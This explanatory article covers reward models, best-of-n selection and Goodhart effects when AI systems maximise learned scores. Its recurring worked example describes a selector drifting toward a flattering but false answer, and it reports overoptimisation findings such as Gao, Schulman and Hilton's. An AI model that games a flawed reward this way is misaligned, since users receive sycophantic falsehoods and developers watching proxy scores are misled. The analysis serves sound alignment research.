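# Explicit optimisation against learned objectives in deployed AI systems

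## Where a maximiser can sit in an AI system

In explicit optimisation against a learned objective, one part of an AI system scores each option and another part searches for the option with the highest score. The scoring part is learned from data. A company might train a neural network on people's judgements of chatbot answers so that it can score new answers (a *reward model*), or train one on past clicks to predict future clicks. Engineers write the search as ordinary code, which might generate twenty answers and keep the one with the highest score, look ahead through the moves of a board game, or sort a few thousand posts by predicted engagement.

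The expected utility maximiser is decision theory's standard model of something that always chooses the option with the highest score. It describes human beings poorly, but some writers on AI safety expect it to describe an advanced AI well, and some picture the maximiser as an identifiable part built into the system. Which part that would be varies between systems, and this matters because a maximiser that runs only during training fails differently from one that runs every time somebody types a question.

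### Utility, the axioms and the money pump

A preference, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is a comparative attitude: to prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy. A utility function turns such comparisons into numbers, one for each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Where the outcome is uncertain, the agent chooses between *prospects*, each a set of outcomes with a probability attached to every one. The expected utility of a prospect X is the probability-weighted average

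EU(X) = Σ P(outcome in X) × u(outcome)

and an expected utility maximiser prefers whichever prospect has the higher average.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Independence requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Continuity rules out infinitely large gaps in preference. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble on A with a small enough chance of C is still better than B, and a gamble on C with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B. Decision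 theorists call choices *coherent* when they are consistent with maximising the expected value of one utility function.

The usual reason for accepting these conditions is that breaking them costs money. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the axioms, opens with a professor who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much more. The professor also prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower pay. The dean charges $20 a swap. After swapping A for C, C for B and B for A, the professor is $60 poorer and faces the same offer as at the start.

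A professor who foresees all the offers can avoid this version. At the last offer the professor would pay to go from B to A, so accepting the second swap means finishing with A and less money. The professor prefers C to that, and so stops at C. But the dean can reorder the offers. He first asks for a fee to leave A in place. If the professor refuses, he offers B, and if the professor refuses that too, he offers C. The professor knows that they would choose C over A at the last step, and so would choose B over C at the step before. Refusing the fee therefore leads to B, and the professor prefers A minus a small fee to B. So the professor pays to keep A, which had been free to keep. Each choice was sensible given the preferences, and the preferences themselves are at fault.

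A Dutch book does the same with bets. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 51 per cent confident in a statement and also 51 per cent confident in its negation. That person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and another 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person spends $1.02, gets back $1 and is certain to lose 2 cents.

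Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about how much such arguments prove about real machines. One limit is clear from the theorem itself, which guarantees that a function fitting the agent's choices exists, but not that anything inside the agent represents that function.

### Having a utility function and fitting one

That distinction resolves much of a March 2017 dispute on LessWrong, a forum that published much early writing on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had given a talk on why aligning AI is hard. *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only* (chaosmage, 2017) summarises the talk's argument in three steps: an agent with incoherent decisions behaves foolishly; an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability) shouldn't behave foolishly, so its decisions must be coherent; and making coherent decisions is the same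 as having a utility function.

chaosmage doubted only the middle step. Humans are the most intelligent organisms on the planet and make very incoherent decisions, while apes, cats, earthworms and bacteria are each easier to model than the last. Human incoherence may even pay: most people who paddle a canoe past the horizon drown, and a few settle the islands of the Pacific. A machine with one unchanging utility function would also find itself in conflict with nearly every other agent, and could not join the kind of institution that makes groups cleverer than their members. On this view a machine that turned the world into paperclips would be dangerous and still count as narrow AI.

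The post gives no data for its ranking of species, and the ranking conflates coherence with predictability. One commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, gave the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which drops its paralysed prey at the nest entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back, drops it and inspects again, by some accounts endlessly. This behaviour is predictable, but no sensible utility function about offspring explains it. The same commenter answered the worry about single goals with the example of a shopper who buys ten fruits to maximise √oranges + √apples. Five of each gives 4.47 and ten of either gives 3.16, so maximising one fixed function produces balanced behaviour.

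Sohl-Dickstein (2023) later surveyed fourteen acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. They drew up a list of 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, which five ranked by intelligence and six others by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein stresses that this was a pilot, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have found the behaviour of intelligent creatures harder to interpret, so a crow could be as single-minded as a sea anemone but look less so.

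Even if the ranking is right, it concerns how well a utility function *describes* behaviour. The more useful replies to chaosmage distinguished this from whether a system *contains* one. Lumifer pointed out that the theorem doesn't imply that an agent knows its utility function or can calculate it. TheAncientGeek added that if an AI has no utility function as a working part, nobody can make it safe by repairing that part. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* recounts an argument that seemingly anything can be described as maximising some utility function, whereas only some intelligent agents are goal-directed.

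Machine learning systems contain many components that resemble utility functions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) treats value functions, objective functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of a utility function and describes them as a central tool of most current systems. However, they occupy different places in a system. A loss function guides training and has no role afterwards, while a chess program may evaluate its value function thousands of times before a single move.

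### Why the score has to be learned

The most literal built-in maximiser is the "wrapper mind". Beren Millidge's *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes it as a planner wrapped round a fixed utility function. The two are separate modules, so any planner would work with any utility function as long as the inputs and outputs match. The planner proposes courses of action, simulates where each one leads, scores each simulated future with the utility function, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The usual example is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent.

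Millidge's complaint is that this design assumes a function nobody knows how to write. In the LessWrong version of the essay, *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, the test case is the paperclip machine. Suppose its utility function reads the machine's camera images. Then paperclips out of view count for nothing, and the machine does best by staring at the ones it has. Suppose instead that the function reads the machine's internal model of the world. Then the designers must know in advance how a mind beyond their own will represent a paperclip, and their function breaks when the representation changes. For goals out in the world, Millidge concludes, the function will have to come from examples by ordinary machine learning. (The essay goes on to some hopeful claims about safety, which other researchers contest.)

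Millidge admits he can't prove this, but it fits engineering practice. Even in board games, where the rules define winning exactly, a planner has to judge unfinished positions, which the rules don't score. The engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote a scoring formula by hand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network that had learned to estimate who was winning.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

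*Direct* optimisation uses a score to compare options when a problem arrives. *Amortised* optimisation uses the score in advance, to train a network to produce good answers straight away.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, states the underlying problem as

y\*(x) ∈ argmin f(y; x)

where x is the situation, y a possible response and f the cost of that response. (Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a score with the sign flipped.) For a robot, x might be the angles and speeds of its joints, y the torques to apply, and f the negative of the estimated value of applying them. A direct optimiser searches over y afresh for every x. An amortised one trains a network, ŷ(x), over many situations until a single pass lands close to y\*. Amos calls the network *fully amortised* if it never accesses f when it produces an answer, and *semi-amortised* if it does, typically by making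 a first guess and improving it step by step.

Amortisation is attractive because it is fast. In one of Amos's examples, which uses an image model trained on handwritten digits, the amortised network solves a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. However, a fully amortised network generalises from the situations in its training and doesn't check its answers against the score. A direct optimiser does, and with more computing time it searches more widely, which is how it finds both brilliant and bizarre answers.

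Many strong systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo used a network to propose promising moves (amortised) and a tree search to compare their continuations (direct). Chatbot developers can use the same reward model either way. They can generate several answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the chatbot until its first answer tends to score well and then run it without the reward model.

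### Four places for a maximiser

| Place | What compares options, and when | What supplies the score | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training only | The training program, before release | A reward model that the finished system can do without | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| Around the network at run time | Program code, on every request or move | A reward model, value network or engagement predictor | Best-of-n selection; tree search and planning in learned models; ranking of feeds and adverts |
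| Inside the network | Computation within the trained weights, which no engineer wrote | Whatever the weights have come to represent, if anything | Emergent preferences; learned planning |
| Nowhere | Nothing | Nothing | A model trained only to predict text, with its answers drawn at random from its own probabilities |

One system can fill several rows. For example, a chatbot may be trained with reinforcement learning and then use a best-of-n selector to choose among its answers. Two maximisers then shape the final answer, one during training and one at run time, and they may share a reward model and therefore its mistakes.

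For the first two rows, anyone with the source code can find the comparison. The third row requires experiments on the network, because a network can behave well without comparing options anywhere. It may instead have stored thousands of habits that look like the pursuit of a goal.

The text predictor in the last row contains no maximiser, even though training minimised its prediction error, because that error measures how well the model guesses the next word, not the effects of its answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) go further and treat this as the natural condition of large language models, which they call dynamical systems that have to be trained to act as optimisers. The paper version adds that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would practically never be one. A critic replied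 in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that systems which write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models do it because training is highly directed. The critic is right, but the reply doesn't establish how far any particular course of training has moved a model out of the last row, which can only be determined by measurement.

### Four answers to one prompt

We can compare the mechanisms with a small invented example in which a model can give four answers to a prompt. An answer's base probability is how often the model gives it under its *base policy*, before any selection or training against a score. The answer's true value is how good it really is, and its proxy score is the number a reward model gives it.

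| Answer | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Flattering but false | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The average true value at the start is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.0 = 0.431, and the average proxy score is almost the same, at 0.427. If we draw two answers of different kinds from the base policy, the proxy ranks them correctly about 97 per cent of the time. By any ordinary test this is an excellent reward model, with one serious error, on a kind of answer that the base policy gives 1 per cent of the time.

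Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The table shows one way this happens. A program that picks the highest of the four scores will return the flattering falsehood every time, and the average true value drops from 0.431 to 0. Millidge describes the planner in such a system as an adversary of its own reward model, because it pushes towards cases where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. A planner that searches better finds these cases more reliably.

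KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so it can also measure how hard a system has optimised. It is the sum, over all answers, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. If nothing has changed, the total is zero. A policy that always gives the good answer is ln(1/0.14) ≈ 1.97 from the base policy. One that always gives the false answer is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61 away, because it has made a very rare answer certain. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the answers have improved, and a policy that always gives the poor answer is only 0.92 away.

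### Three things "exploitable" can mean

Discussions of whether a maximiser is easy to exploit tend to conflate separate weaknesses. An agent open to a *money pump* has inconsistent preferences, and anyone who knows them can lead it through a cycle of trades to a certain loss. The exploiter doesn't need to know more about the world than the agent does. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the exploiter not know more, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

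A Go program can prefer winning to losing in every position, with no cycles in its preferences, and still lose because it misjudges an unusual arrangement of stones. A player who has studied the program can steer the game into that arrangement. The remedy is better judgement of that position, since making the program's preferences more consistent would not help.

A system can also be *misled by errors in its own score*, with no opponent present. For example, the program that always takes the highest proxy score gives the false answer every time, because that answer scores highest. This happens even though its ranking of the four answers is complete and transitive, so nobody could lead it through a cycle of choices.

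## How a score is learned from human judgements

The errors that mislead a maximiser enter the score while engineers are building it. For a chatbot's reward model, the raw material is a set of comparisons. A judge reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one, and the developers collect thousands of these choices. They then assume that every answer has a quality r, and that the chance of a judge picking A depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

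P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If answer A scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than answer B, two judges in three are expected to pick A. If it scores 2.2 higher, nine in ten are.

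To compute r, engineers usually take a trained language model and add a small output layer that turns its representation of the prompt and answer into one number. They then adjust the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimise is

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the model gave the judge's choice a low probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its review of the statistical literature that this procedure recovers the true scores if judges choose according to the formula.

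Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so the data also give no basis for comparing a 3 on a poem with a 2 on a tax question. The differences measure how far judges agree, which may not match how much they care. If 99 judges in 100 slightly prefer the answer without a typing error, the fitted gap is 4.6. If 55 in 100 prefer an answer because it could save a life, and the other 45 prefer the other answer for its tone, the gap is 0.2. By contrast, the gaps in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function reflect which gambles the agent would accept.

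### A cycle that disappears in the fit

Giving each answer a single number also forces the judges' preferences into a ranking, even if they don't form one. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences are cyclic even though each judge's are transitive, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

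Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show why no scores can fit all three comparisons. To fit them, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) must each equal ln 2, so they must add up to about 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Training still returns whichever scores fit the comparisons least badly. One candidate set gives all three answers the same score. Another gives A 1.39, B 0.69 and C 0, which matches two of the comparisons exactly.

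| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first answer | Prediction from equal scores | Prediction from the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| B against C | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| C against A | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Average loss | 0.637 (lowest possible) | 0.693 | 0.807 |

When two-thirds of judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the ranking a reward model learns can depend on which pairs the judges were shown. If they saw each pair equally often, equal scores fit best, because scores that rank A above B and B above C are badly wrong about C and A. The model then predicts an even split on all three pairs, and the cycle disappears. If nobody compared C with A, scores that rank A above B and B above C can fit the data perfectly, and the model predicts that 80 per cent prefer A to C when only a third do. In both cases the developers end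 up with a utility function for a group that has none, and a program that maximises it will look more consistent than the people it learned from.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists only if the log odds of the judges' choices add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Judges who pay more attention to some comparisons than others will usually break this condition. Even when it holds, the score can be poor. If inattentive judges default to familiar formats or concise answers, a Bradley-Terry score can represent that preference exactly. It will then rank the worse answer higher whenever the preference favours that answer and outweighs the difference in quality that the judges noticed.

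A network that can distinguish more answers isn't necessarily more accurate. If it can't tell A from C, it has to give them the same score, which is an error but also hides the cycle. If it can tell all three answers apart, the cycle becomes a source of error. Dong and colleagues prove that the total error splits exactly into these two parts. In their tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, enlarging the representation reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The datasets were small and the text encoders were off-the-shelf, so the experiments don't show how much error cycles cause in a commercial reward model.

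### Whose preferences the score represents

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the fitted score represents when judges differ. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or instructions. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. In the cycle above, each answer is preferred to one of the others two thirds of the time and to the remaining one a third of the time, so all three tie.

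Borda count can differ sharply from average benefit. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for people on low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and use invented figures for utility. Reading the extra paragraph lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and raises each other user's by 20. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so an expected utility maximiser would mention the grant. But four in five comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out, so the reward model learns to score the answer that mentions it lower.

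More data wouldn't correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda count ranking and the average utility ranking agree when the hidden influences act like the same random noise on every answer. Asking judges different questions might help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result by Qin and others that identifying the types of judge in the pool requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Borda count is also open to tactical voting, so a judge who wants to influence the reward model can gain by misreporting their preferences.

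The same paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness labels for 3.7 per cent, and one trained on both for 25.1 per cent. The researchers then trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that divided the judges. The better version of this method lowered the rate to 13.4 per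 cent. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model trained on both sets of labels.

Other researchers have dropped the assumption of a ranking. A general preference model takes two answers and returns a score s for the pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the score need only change sign when the answers are swapped, so that s(A, B) = −s(B, A). This allows cycles. For example, we could place A, B and C at equal distances round a circle and let s be the sine of the angle from the first answer in a pair to the second. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin.

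When no answer ranks first, training needs a different target. Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and others, treats alignment as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In our three-answer cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. However, this method doesn't give each answer a number that a program could sort by. Developers can get one by averaging an answer's results against all the others, but that brings back the Borda count.

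### Scores with other sources

The reward models described so far give one score to a complete answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of the working. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends process reward models where the quality of the steps matters, because a score for the outcome can't distinguish a sound derivation from a flawed one that reaches the right answer. However, somebody has to judge every step. To test its reward model on computer-use tasks, *RLAnything* (2026) had a larger language model evaluate each step eight times and treated the majority verdict as correct, so one model's judgements were checked against another's. Process reward models can also reward fluency. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers corrupted steps of an argument but kept the prose smooth, and the steps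 could keep their high scores.

Value networks for games, like engagement predictors, learn from events rather than opinions. Engineers have a program play many games, label each position with the eventual winner, and train a network to predict the label. The rules of the game determine the winner, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it does depend on how well the players continued from that position, and the network's predictions are guesses for positions unlike any in its training games.

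A *verifier* applies a fixed rule and involves no learning. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected result. Unlike a learned reward model, a verifier doesn't need retraining as the policy improves, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that automatic checks in mathematics usually look only at the final answer and sometimes misread it, and that a set of unit tests (short checks of whether code gives the right output) is never complete. Some systems combine verifiers with learned models. For its programming tasks, *RLAnything* had a language model write 32 unit tests per problem, so the tests ran mechanically but a learned model chose what they checked.

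### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. The model reads the answers, often writes out its reasons, and then picks the best one or scores each. Some developers give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria to apply. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots had complied with risky requests, with a different rubric for each type of request.

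A single judge that compares answers in pairs can produce cycles, even without disagreement between people. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. For each instruction in a standard test set, they had a language model compare every pair of answers from three chatbots. It compared each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was between 21 and 23 per cent whichever chatbots it compared.

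When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots they compared, so the averaged results give a consistent ranking. A system that selects among answers to one prompt can't average this way, so the rate per instruction is the relevant one. Its candidate answers also come from the same chatbot and are likely to be close in quality. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to do little, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited improvement. Both judges that Xu and colleagues tested are now old, and the large gap between them suggests that current models may be more consistent.

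### How well tests predict use

The usual test of a reward model is whether it ranks answers correctly. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five areas the model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones, but only 66.3 per cent at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

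These benchmark scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues used a chatbot to generate 16 answers to each question in seven other test sets, then used each of 113 reward models to select one answer per question. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same team trained a chatbot against each of 17 reward models with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced chatbots of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers barely helped because their base model differed from the chatbot's. The paper recommends using the top reward model's recipe to train a new one from a base model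 in the chatbot's own family.

Later results are less encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured improvement with another reward model, which is a weakness, although they saw similar trends when a GPT model compared the answers instead. They attribute the low correlation to the fact that ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A mistake about an answer that the chatbot almost never gives has little effect on training, while the same mistake about a common answer can hold it back. They devised a measure that ignores errors among low-scoring answers. It usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

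*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, were within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers used each judge to train the same chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot improved with Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

The judges' written reasons suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, a user's presentation has gone badly and the sympathetic reply is better. A judge can pick that reply because it uses bullet points, and the benchmark marks the verdict as correct. On RewardBench 2, 36.7 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A chatbot trained against such a judge can learn to use bullet points without being sympathetic. This comparison covers only two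 judges, but Lai and colleagues also trained new judges to match reference reasons as well as verdicts, and chatbots trained with those judges did better. Gemini-3-Pro had by far the lowest rate of unsound reasons, but that figure deserves caution because Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference reasons and graded every judge against them.

Designers of new benchmarks regularly claim that theirs predict how well a reward model will work in use better than earlier ones did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of 18,593 prompts, and checked it against the results of actual training runs. It reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow individual users' tastes, reports a much higher correlation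 than other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n selection and PPO. None of these benchmarks solves the problem, described by Gui and colleagues, that best-of-n selection depends on the few highest scores while a benchmark averages over scores of every size.

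## Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a program samples n answers to the same prompt from a chatbot and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The chatbot's weights stay the same. Developers can increase the optimisation by raising n, but the computation required grows in proportion.

### How far selection can move a policy

An answer's *score quantile*, u, is the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lands below a given u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the returned answer's quantile:

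p(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 1, the returned answer is equally likely to come from any percentile of the score distribution. With n = 64, half of the returned answers come from above the 98.9th percentile, and 47 per cent come from the top 1 per cent. These figures depend only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect.

The same density tells us how far selection moves the policy. At quantile u, the ratio of the new probability to the old is n uⁿ⁻¹. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new distribution, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so

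KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact when no two answers tie. With ties it is an upper bound, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites it in that form. The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further unit of KL takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so best-of-n is an inefficient way to move a policy far.

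### The four answers again

In the invented example from the first section, the base policy's answers are 40 per cent poor, 45 per cent ordinary, 14 per cent good and 1 per cent flattering falsehoods, which have the highest proxy score but no true value. The selector returns a falsehood whenever one appears among the n answers, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It returns a good answer if at least one appears and no falsehood does, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ. It returns an ordinary answer with probability 0.85ⁿ − 0.40ⁿ and a poor one with probability 0.40ⁿ. Weighting the proxy scores and true values by these probabilities gives the averages below.

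| n | Chance of returning the falsehood | Average proxy score | Average true value | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.427 | 0.431 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.644 | 0.648 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 12% | 0.788 | 0.741 | 1.64 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.895 | 0.473 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.985 | 0.069 | 4.55 |

True value peaks at n = 13. The chance that a fourteenth answer is good and replaces an ordinary one adds 0.0068 to the average, but the chance that it is the falsehood subtracts 0.0074. By n = 64 the system does hardly better than a single random answer, and by n = 256 it does far worse. The proxy score rises throughout, so developers tracking only that score would see steady improvement.

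### When decline must come

To find out whether a real system will decline, let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at score quantile u. In the example, Q is 0.2 up to the 40th percentile, 0.5 up to the 85th, 0.9 up to the 99th and zero above that. The average true value of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

Gui and colleagues prove that if Q never falls, V never falls either. If Q rises and then keeps falling up to the top quantile, V has a single peak at some finite n. They also show that an error confined to the top fraction δ of answers changes V by at most nδ times the range of true values. An error in the top 1 per cent therefore has little effect while n is well below 100, so an experiment with 32 answers per prompt can't rule out a decline at n = 1,000.

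The shape of Q near the top depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the proxy score is this true value plus an independent error. A score of 5 then comes from either a good answer with an error of 4 or a bad answer with an error of 5.

- If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5. For a score of 10 the corresponding factor is over 13,000. Very high scores point ever more strongly to good answers, so raising n keeps helping.
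- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, whose tails shrink exponentially, the factor is 2.7 however high the score. True value rises and then levels off.
- If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the factor shrinks towards 1. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom it is 2.2 at a score of 5, 1.5 at 10 and 1.04 at 100. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and the average true value falls back to that of a random answer.

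Gui and colleagues prove these three results for any true value with an upper limit. Gaussian errors are no longer safe, however, if their spread depends on the answer's quality. When the worst answers have the most variable scores, they supply most of the extreme scores, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. This happened in one simulation even though the proxy ranked answers with 83 per cent accuracy.

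The simulations also show that a decline can appear only at large n. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value had peaked and fallen by n = 512 at every level of correlation between proxy and true value. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually return to the average.

### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against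 each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and a larger β means that errors reduce the gains sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The researchers say that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

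The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and the formula's coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

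Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising KL during training did no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

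Independent Gaussian errors can't explain these curves, because they would never have made the gold score fall. However, the gold model was a neural network, so the experiment measured how well one network's scores can replace another's. It did not measure the n at which human judges would have started to object.

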